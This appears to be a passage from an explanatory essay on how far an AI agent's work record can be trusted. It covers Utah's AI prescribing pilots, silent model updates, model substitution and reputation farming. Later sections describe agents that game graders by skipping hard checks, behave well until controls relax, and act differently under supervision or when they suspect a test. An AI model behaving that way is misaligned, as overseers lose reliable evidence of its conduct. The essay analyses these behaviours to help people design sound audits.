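These bounds hold only if the physicians catch every error and Nolla doesn't change the app between stages. If the physicians caught only half of the errors, 500 apparently clean cases would give a bound of 1.2%.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions allow weaker results than those in the table. If the physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets the 95% target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, that result alone would still be compatible with such events in 3% of patients. The main reason to expect far fewer is what doctors already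 know about topical acne drugs, which Nolla calls "well understood" and "low risk". The pilot relies much more on that knowledge than on its first 100 patients.

The third stage catches common errors well but often misses rare ones. A single bad prescription with no reported side effect has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the app makes the same mistake 22 times, a physician has a 90% chance of seeing at least one case. By then most of the affected patients will have used the treatment, which is tolerable for a skin cream with mild side effects but wouldn't be for a heart drug.

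Doctors don't treat 30,000 patients without an error before they get a license. Sunil cites Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts, who want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who have years of education, testing and training. That training is prior evidence, because licensing boards have seen how thousands of earlier graduates turned out. Nobody has a comparable history for AI prescribers. A fault in the app can also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

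### One task at a time

Another Utah pilot shows why a good record on one task shouldn't count for too much on the next. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely.

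Renewing a prescription is a different job, which requires checking whether a drug that someone else prescribed is still right for the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. In the remaining cases they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request, which brought the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. The system declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

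The 99.2% urgent-care figure was a poor forecast of how often physicians would accept the system's renewals, which was 91%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the system is worse at renewals. The renewal results are limited because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

Tasks can differ within one job, too. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can renew that class on its own, but Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients in total. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals of blood pressure drugs, the error rate for that class would be below about 1.2%. If 250 patients were spread over 190 drugs, many drugs would have only one or two cases, and physicians could easily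 miss an error specific to one of them.

The invoice firm has the same problem with fraud. If 20 of its 10,000 invoices were fraudulent and the agent stopped them all, its record on fraud is only 20 successes, because the other 9,980 invoices show how it handles honest suppliers. With that record, the agent could still let through up to 14% of fraudulent invoices.

The more severe a failure is, the lower the bound on its rate needs to be. Suppose a wrong tax code costs the firm $20 to correct and a fraudulent payment costs it $20,000. After 300 clean invoices, each kind of failure could still occur on up to 1% of invoices, for an average cost per invoice of up to 20 cents for tax codes and up to $200 for fraud. To bring the fraud figure down to 20 cents, the firm would need 300,000 clean invoices, enough to show a rate below one in 100,000. The record of 300 invoices may therefore be good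 enough to let the agent enter tax codes on its own, but not to let it pay bills.

Regulators also sort errors by severity. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. A clinician still had to authorize every request at that point, so the absence of reported serious incidents was stronger evidence about the system and its reviewers together than about the system alone.

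Instead of proving that severe failures are rare, the firm can make them less severe by limiting what the agent may pay. If it accepts an average loss of up to $1 per invoice, it can set the limit by the rule of three:

| Clean invoices so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Highest payment without a clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $10,000 |

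This scheme relies on the agent's record with small payments, which is weak evidence of how it will handle large ones. Large invoices have more complicated terms and attract more fraud, and an agent or a fraudster could also behave well until the limit rises. Before each increase in the limit, the firm should therefore have the agent process invoices of the next size while a clerk still approves every payment, and count only those invoices toward the increase.

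Legal permission can be just as specific. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts Nolla from certain rules for 12 months, but only for the services in its proposal. The company can't use the exemption to treat another skin condition, and the state says the agreement is not an endorsement. Tuan and Sanyal's certificates likewise list the actions an agent may take. A bank's compliance agent might be allowed to report suspicious transactions but not to approve loans. More freedom to act alone would require more test tasks and a higher pass rate.

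Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make a similar proposal for agents that act through a person's online accounts. A website would have to admit a certified agent, but the agent could do only what the account holder had authorized, and the account holder could withdraw permission at any time. Under this proposal, the invoice firm could withdraw the agent's permission to pay bills after one fraudulent payment and still let it enter tax codes.

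## Whether the record belongs to the agent now in use

A teacher can read a year's portfolio as the history of one student, even if the student's writing improves, but an AI agent's record may cover several agents under one product name. The vendor can replace the model, update the scaffold or rewrite the instructions overnight without changing the name. The agent can also change without the vendor, for example by saving a note about a supplier in May and relying on it in June. A record of invoices from March to August may therefore include no work by the agent the firm uses in September.

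### What each entry should identify

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI companies disclose about changes to models they have already released. Some changes, such as further training or compression, affect the model itself. Others affect the system around it, including its instructions, safety filters, tools and computing budget. A company may also run different versions in its chatbot and in its API, the interface through which other software uses the model.

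A model's name can hide all of this. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. The hosting company matters too, because Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. An entry in the portfolio should therefore identify every part that could have affected the result:

| Part | What to record | What could change under the same product name |
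| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Fixed version and hosting company | The provider points the name to a newer model |
| Settings | Time allowed for reasoning, spending limit | The vendor lowers a default to save money |
| Scaffold | Version number | An update removes earlier steps from the model's view |
| Instructions | Full text, including the firm's own | Someone adds a sentence asking for shorter answers |
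| Tools | Versions and permissions | The accounting system renames a field |
| Memory | A copy of the agent's notes at the start of the task | The agent saves a wrong tax code |
| People | Who set the task and who edited the output | A clerk corrects the amount before approving it |

The entry also needs a date, a task number and a result. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asks benchmark operators for a similar but shorter list: agent, task, outcome, scaffold, model and submission date. These would go in one file, with a row for each agent and task.

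Each failure should be recorded by type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger. They found that if the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. For the invoice agent, the corresponding errors are sending a good invoice to the clerk and paying a fraudster.

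The firm can record its own instructions exactly, but it usually has to rely on the provider to say which model it is using. None of the nine companies let outsiders confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files. Changing the files changes the code, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version.

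### How much the parts matter

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one part of an agent changes and the rest stay the same. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, along with specialist models it could use. They varied how much information the agent had about the right specialist model, whether it kept its reasoning from step to step, how firmly they instructed it to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of Qwen model it ran on. They tried all 432 combinations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

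The information had the largest effect on all three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own. One of these tasks was recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. Its average scores at the best and worst levels of information differed by 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs. Across the three model sizes, the difference was 0.7 times that spread. A firm that rewrites its agent's instructions may therefore change the agent's performance more than a vendor that swaps the model.

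This order doesn't hold for every agent. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. They also found that about 54% of the variance among genuine attempts came from repeating the same setup. A better or worse result just after an update may therefore be luck, and the firm needs many results from both versions to know whether it is.

Instructions and tools can also have very different effects on the same behavior. Telling agents more firmly to check their answers barely changed how they checked them, but giving them a tool that scored their answer against the correct one roughly tripled the share of runs that checked against a reference. Few real jobs come with a correct answer to check against, but the result is a good reason to record the agent's tools as well as its instructions.

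Scaffold changes seem to affect success rates more than rankings. Using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds, Ndzomga predicted an agent's full score from its results on some of the tasks, based on how the two were related for other agents. The best predictions explained 90% of the variance in scores when those other agents could include ones with the same scaffold, and 65% when they could not, although the second figure covers one benchmark fewer. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

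This suggests that a claim like "better than the rival product" may still hold after a scaffold change even if "98% correct" no longer does. But Ndzomga didn't follow individual agents through an update, and the agents differed a lot in ability, which makes them easier to rank. A new scaffold could easily reverse the order of two closely matched products.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

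By Abraham and Bucknall's count, DeepSeek changed the model behind deepseek-chat about once every two months. Suppose an agent does 200 tasks a week and its vendor replaces the model after eight weeks, when the record contains 1,600 results. If all are correct and independent, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.2%, but that bound applies to an agent the firm no longer uses.

The vendor replaces the model too often for the invoice firm to support stricter claims. The firm would need 18 months to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, and the vendor would replace the model nine times in that period.

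A firm can ask for a fixed version and keep it until the record is long enough. But the firm then misses improvements, including fixes for known faults, and providers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September 10.

### Reusing old evidence after a change

After an update, the firm can give each old result a weight between 0, which discards it, and 1, which counts it as if nothing had changed. With a weight of 0.25, the 1,600 old successes count as 400. If the new version then completes 200 tasks without a failure, the firm has the equivalent of 600 successes, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%.

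| Weight of each old result | Equivalent number of clean results | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.12 | 392 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1,800 | 0.2% |

The choice of weight changes the bound ninefold, and the vendor has an interest in a high weight after a good record and a low one after a bad record. The customer or an outside auditor should therefore choose the weight, before seeing the new results. They can base it on which parts changed, how far earlier updates moved the failure rate, and how the old and new versions compare on the same tasks.

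They should also decide in advance when to drop the old evidence. Suppose two of the 200 new tasks fail. The bound is about 1% if the old results are given a weight of 0.25, and about 3% if they are dropped. If the update had made no difference, two failures in 1,800 tasks would both fall among the last 200 only about 1% of the time. The new version is therefore probably worse, and 3% is the safer figure.

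*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to derive the value of old evidence from the assessor's confidence that the new context is no worse than the old one. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how reliable it will be in summer. The assessor sets this confidence at 90%, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With these and other assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of about 0.12.

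The gain also levels off as the winter record grows, as it should, because winter driving can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. With a fixed weight, the gain keeps growing. At a weight of 0.25, a vendor with a million old successes could claim the equivalent of 250,000 clean results for a model it has just released.

However, the example changes the car's surroundings, not its software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor can count rainy days in both seasons but can't compare two large AI models by inspecting them in a similar way. The 0.12 therefore illustrates the method and should not be reused for a new model.

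Unlike the car maker, the firm can run the old invoices through the new version on a copy of its accounting system and check the entries against the correct answers it already has. Running all 1,600 would cost at most about $3,200 at the two dollars an attempt that Kapoor and colleagues paid for benchmark runs. A clean result would bring the bound back to about 0.2% within days, without any weighting.

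Testing the new version on past invoices works only if it hasn't seen the answers, in training or in its own memory. The test also can't reproduce a supplier's reply to a question the old version never asked, and past invoices won't include a trick that fraudsters invented last week.

### Changes that nobody announced

These calculations all assume that the firm knows when the agent changed. In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had become worse, although Anthropic hadn't announced a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic eventually found three bugs. One sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted some outputs, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

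A score from the day of a model's release can't reveal a fault that begins months later. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates one of the faults in Claude's output from August 5 to September 4 and thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

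The scaffold can cause similar trouble while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the agent faster. It told users about this change, and reversed it on April 7 after they complained.
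- On March 26, it released an update that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it was doing things.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

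The API was unaffected, so a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown no change. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The memory bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which is normal in ordinary work, such as when someone goes to lunch, but unlikely in a short automated test.

A portfolio's chance of revealing the decline depends on its size and on how much worse the agent becomes. Suppose the invoice agent normally makes four errors in 400 invoices a week, and the accountant grades them all. The firm could investigate any week with ten or more errors. If errors are independent, this would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the error rate tripled, the firm would have about a 76% chance of noticing in the first week.

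Smaller declines are much harder to detect. If a fault affects 16% of requests and doubles their error rate, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the firm would need about 25,000 graded invoices, which is more than a year's work, but Anthropic's fault lasted a month. A provider with millions of users could detect such a fault much sooner if it graded enough of their work and sorted the results by server.

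A success rate can also fall because people use the agent differently, even if the agent hasn't changed. When users complained about OpenAI's coding agent in autumn 2025, OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reported no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the agent switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But users had also changed how they worked. More of their sessions were long enough for the agent to summarize the conversation and start again from the summary, and its performance fell each time it did.

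To separate these causes, the firm could have the agent process the same 50 old invoices every night. If the agent does worse on those too, it has probably changed. If it does worse only on new invoices, the work may have become harder, or the 50 may not include the kind of invoice that triggers the fault.

### Detecting a different model behind the same name

Researchers can also detect a changed model without grading any work. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each offering a particular model from a particular provider. They asked for one token in reply and the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

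The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Almost all affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it made changes regularly. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return the necessary probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change made the model worse.

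Some companies that resell access to models substitute cheaper ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A reseller could make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 replies costing less than 16 cents gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution at that rate. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, it never detected the substitution. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude.

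Tests for swapped models can also lead to false accusations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The flags came from real technical differences, such as how precisely each provider stored the model's numbers, and didn't mean that anyone had swapped the model.

Instructions added by a provider can also change a model's wording enough to make it look like another model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies a model by the tools it chooses. For example, the model has to send an email and can use equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and the method distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models. Adding instructions to an unchanged model caused a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67%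 and 53% for two text-based methods. For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's model with the one on the developer's own API, but then has to trust the developer.

The firm can use such a test to decide when to examine its portfolio more closely. If the test finds a change on June 12, the accountant can compare invoices from before and after that date, which is easier than searching six months of results for a decline that might have started at any time.

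### Whose work it is

Even if the agent stays the same, people or other agents may have done part of its work. Suppose the clerk corrects 60 of 1,000 entries before approving them. The accounts now contain 1,000 correct entries, but the agent produced only 940 of them. The firm can track the difference by saving both the agent's unedited output and the final version. Counting the changed characters isn't enough to judge the edits, because correcting one digit in a bank account number matters more than rewriting a comment.

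Saving both versions doesn't reveal help the agent received before it started. In the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the most detailed level of information was a full recipe for the task. An agent that follows an accountant's recipe may produce perfect entries with no edits, but a customer without that accountant may get much worse results with the same agent. Vermont's graders had the same difficulty with help from parents, but a firm can keep the instructions with the output.

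Several agents may also share a task. One might read the invoice, another match it to an order, and a third make the payment. If each agent's portfolio lists the same 1,000 invoices, a vendor could advertise 3,000 successful tasks. If the matching agent corrects the reading agent's mistakes, the final entries make the reading agent look better than it is. The record should list each invoice once and save what each agent received and passed on. To find out how much one agent contributes, the firm can replace it on a sample of invoices and compare the results. Without that test, the agent's portfolio describes the whole team, and if any member is later replaced, the record belongs to a different team from the one in use.

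### What a signed log can prove

A vendor can sign its logs to make them harder to falsify. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone later changes even one character in the log, the signature no longer matches. The vendor can also include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. If it sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, it can't later rebuild the whole chain without the auditor being able to detect it.

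A signature proves that the key holder signed this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text was true. A vendor can sign an entry that names the wrong model or leaves out the clerk's corrections, and it can do some of the work without logging it. Outside auditors can rarely prevent this. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they usually have to check a hosted model afterwards and have no control over the provider's internal logging.

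Cryptographic methods can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but Chauvin and colleagues note that these methods need the provider's cooperation. One method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for everyday use. Such a proof would also cover only the model, so the firm would still need evidence about the scaffold and the people involved.

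It is more practical to have each party sign its own part of the record. The model's provider could sign each reply together with the version that produced it, the accounting system could sign each change to an entry, and the clerk could sign each approval. The vendor would then need help from the others to falsify the whole record. Suppose the vendor's log records that the agent entered a supplier's bank details on June 3 without human help. If the accounting system's log shows that the clerk's account changed those details a minute before the payment, the auditor knows which entry to ask about.

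## Records built to win trust

The GitHub account "Kai Gritun" was created on February 1, 2026. Within two weeks, the AI agent behind it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 software projects and had 23 changes accepted across 22 of them. The agent then emailed Nolan Lawson, who works for the security company Socket and maintains the PouchDB database. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned six or more merged pull requests on the AI assistant OpenClaw, and offered to work on PouchDB. Its GitHub profile didn't disclose that it was an AI agent. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw.

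Socket calls this reputation farming, generating activity to look trustworthy. Nobody reported malicious code. Human reviewers had accepted the changes, and Socket agreed that the projects had benefited from them. It warned that an agent can now gain trust quickly, and that its operator can turn it into influence or income. Socket sells protection against attacks on open-source software, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat. But Qi and colleagues found that projects accept a larger share of pull requests from agents with long records of merged work, so operators do have an incentive to build such records.

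The email left out the other 80 or so pull requests, which had been rejected or were still pending. An attempt register would have included them.

People padded their GitHub records before agents made it easy. Pursell (2024) warned in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* that accounts were commenting on or approving pull requests closed long before. The account's activity feed then showed that it had approved a merged change in a well-known project (Gooding, 2024, *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*). OpenClaw had badges for the number of pull requests a contributor had merged, and its maintainers took a high number as a reason to trust someone. Some people responded by copying other contributors' pull requests to raise their count, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

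### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression software that many Linux systems include. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor called Jia Tan, whose real identity is unknown:

- In October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change. More followed.
- In spring 2022, other accounts began complaining about slow progress and urging the project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that this was an unpaid hobby.
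- By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.
- In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

A programmer named Andres Freund found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins were using unusually large amounts of processor time. By then it had reached test versions of major Linux systems, but not their stable releases.

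Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, studied the project's history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Most of the rest was documentation and translation work, which took less effort than code and attracted less scrutiny. In hindsight, they found some warning signs, such as sudden changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project. But an enthusiastic volunteer might show the same signs, and a maintainer who suspected every such person would drive away useful help.

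Jia Tan worked for 28 months before adding the backdoor, while Kai Gritun built its record in two weeks. But having one change accepted in each of 22 projects takes much less trust than getting permission to publish a project's releases. Kai Gritun's record is therefore not enough to establish Socket's conclusion that an attacker could now build Jia Tan's reputation much faster. Still, an agent can work on hundreds of projects at once, and an attacker needs only one of them to grant that permission.

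### Cheap identities

An agent's operator can also discard a bad record by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to study what happens when people can do this for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. The table shows what a player gets:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
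| --- | --- | --- |
| The player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| The player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Players can cooperate all the time if their names are permanent, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the last round. When players can change names whenever they like, a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and come back as a newcomer with no history.

Newcomers can overcome this distrust by "paying their dues", which means cooperating while established players cheat them. A player who cheats and then changes names gains 1 in that round but usually loses 2 in the next, when an established player cheats them and they get −1 instead of 1. This makes cheating unprofitable, but established players cheat honest newcomers too. Each meeting between a newcomer and an established player also produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2. If 10% of players are new in each round, 18% of pairs will be of this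 kind, and total payoffs will be 9% lower than with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation if players sometimes make mistakes or a few of them are malicious.

A new AI agent might have to earn trust through months of free trials, or through a long period in which a clerk approves every payment. Even an honest vendor has to go through this, because buyers can't tell it from a dishonest one that closed its last company and renamed its product.

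Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which makes a new name expensive but keeps out honest people who can't afford it. The other is to have a trusted organization give each person a single pseudonym for each community, which would preserve their privacy and prevent them from starting over under a new name. One vendor may legitimately run many AI agents, so the lasting identity should belong to whoever is responsible for the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal.

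Without such links, one owner can write its own references. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains, where anyone can register an agent and leave feedback on other people's agents. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, put the number of registered identities at more than 550,000 by October 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026 and flagged most of the reviewers as apparently coordinated:

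| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | Median cost of manipulating a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

The flags depend on signs that can have innocent explanations, such as reviewers' accounts receiving their first money from the same source. But more than 98% of the feedback came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader couldn't tell whether the reviewer had ever used the agent. Owners can also transfer a registered identity, so a buyer might acquire a good record without having done any of the work.

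*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing ratings on payments instead. Its method rates a provider by how past payments connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard recommendation method. However, the 66 million payments in the data averaged about nine cents, so an attack on a small buyer could still be cheap.

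### Why honest ratings rise

Ratings can become less informative even if every reviewer is a real customer. Buyers on online marketplaces, such as those for freelance work, rate sellers after each job. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings had risen substantially over time on five marketplaces. Better work could explain some of the rise, but an earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of it on one marketplace to buyers' lower standards.

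Filippas and colleagues explain that buyers don't want to harm the seller. If most sellers have five stars, four stars looks like a complaint, so a fairly satisfied buyer gives five. This raises the average further and makes four stars look even worse. Buyers were candid when the marketplace kept their feedback private, but ratings started to inflate once it became public.

A clerk may hesitate to give an invoice agent a low rating that embarrasses the colleague who bought it or starts an argument with the vendor, though the clerk probably won't worry about the agent's feelings. The firm can reduce this pressure by keeping individual grades private and publishing only totals. It can also ask for facts, such as whether the amount was correct, instead of a star rating.

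### Training toward the record

A developer can also make an agent better at producing a good record without making it better at the job. This doesn't require dishonesty, because graded past work is valuable training data and a developer will naturally want to train its agent on the entries that customers rejected.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 60 errors in 1,000 entries. Half are obvious from the entry itself, such as a missing tax code, and the clerk catches 80% of those. The other half are visible only to someone who reads the supplier's contract, and the clerk catches 10%. The vendor then trains the agent to avoid rejections. The agent learns to fill in every field neatly, but it also learns to skip the contract, since reading it takes time and rarely affects approval:

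| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Total errors | Errors the clerk catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 60 | 27 |
| After training | 10 | 50 | 60 | 13 |

The recorded error rate has halved, from 2.7% to 1.3%, but the agent makes as many errors as before, and they are harder to find. Kentucky's inflated school scores may have had a similar cause.

Choosing among versions can inflate a record even without such training. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions of its agent, each of which succeeds on 95% of tasks, and tries each on 400 tasks. By luck, the best will score about 97%. If the vendor releases that version and publishes its trial record, customers should expect its success rate to fall back to 95%.

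The remedy in both cases is a sample that the developer didn't use for training or selection, graded by someone who checks more than the usual clerk does. The auditor should also keep some of the audited cases secret. If the vendor trains the next version on every error the auditor finds, the firm will learn less from the same audit each year. GitHub's account of OpenClaw shows how hard it is to find a lasting signal. The maintainers now look for transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent, screenshots and evidence of testing. These are more informative than a count of merges, but people may learn to produce them for show as well.

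### What a clean record reveals about motives

Suppose the firm begins with a 5% suspicion that its invoice agent is untrustworthy, in the sense that it would misuse a sufficiently good opportunity. The cause could be a flaw in the model's training or secret instructions from the vendor. The agent then produces a clean record. By Bayes' rule, the firm's suspicion should now be:

(0.05 × *U*) / (0.05 × *U* + 0.95 × *T*)

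*U* is the chance that an untrustworthy agent would produce this record, and *T* is the chance that a trustworthy one would. If the two are equal, they cancel and the suspicion stays at 5%. The table shows the results when *T* is 99%.

| Chance that an untrustworthy agent would produce the record | Suspicion after a clean record |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 5% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

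The formula doesn't include the number of invoices, so a longer record helps only if it is harder for an untrustworthy agent to produce. If such an agent would misbehave at random on one invoice in 100, 1,000 clean invoices practically rule out such an agent. But if it would misbehave only on payments above $50,000, a million smaller invoices would leave the probability that the agent is untrustworthy at 5%. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only when the agent is equally likely to fail on every task.

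For XZ Utils, *U* was close to 100%. The attacker needed a good record to gain control, so an attacker would do two years of useful work just as an honest volunteer would. Likewise, Kai Gritun's accepted changes fit both an operator looking for customers and one preparing an attack.

A clean record also changes which kind of untrustworthy agent is most likely to remain. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance that the agent misbehaves at the first opportunity and a 1% chance that it waits. The first kind would have a clean record only 10% of the time, and the second 99% of the time. After a clean record, the probability of the first kind falls to about 0.4%, while that of the second stays at about 1%. The total falls from 5% to 1.5%, but most of the remaining risk comes from agents that wait, which could do the most damage once the firm relaxes its controls.

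Nobody knows the value of *U*. To estimate it, researchers would need a set of agents they knew to be untrustworthy, and the ones they have caught may differ from the ones they haven't. The firm can still use the formula to compare sources of evidence by asking, for each one, how differently trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would behave.

### Whether ordinary work avoids the problem of tests

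Recent AI models often suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic reported in November 2026, so a good test result is weaker evidence.

Ordinary work partly avoids this problem. A real invoice has none of the artificial details that might reveal a test, and the result matters in its own right. If the agent mistakes the invoice for a test and handles it carefully, the supplier is still paid the right amount.

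An agent may treat its early work as a trial, and the firm often runs it as one. If a clerk approves every payment for the first six months and nobody does afterwards, a portfolio from those six months shows only how the agent works under supervision. The agent could behave differently later even if it never suspected it was being formally tested.

Ordinary work also contains few serious temptations. In six months of invoices, the agent may never have a chance to divert a large sum. A staged test can include many such chances, but the agent may recognize them as staged, so the firm needs both portfolios and tests. It can also compare tasks where the agent's log mentions a possible test with similar tasks where it doesn't. If the agent behaves worse on the second group, that is a clear warning. If it behaves the same on both, the firm learns less, because the agent may suspect a test without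 writing it in the log.

### Varied stakes and unannounced audits

To make a clean record more informative, the firm has to include work that trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would handle differently. It can give the agent invoices of all sizes from the start, while the accounting system holds large payments until a clerk approves them. It can also mix in realistic test invoices that offer a chance to break the rules, and keep doing so after the trial ends.

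Audits should likewise be random and continue for as long as the firm uses the agent. Because random checks usually miss rare failures, the firm should also check every entry that could cause a large loss.

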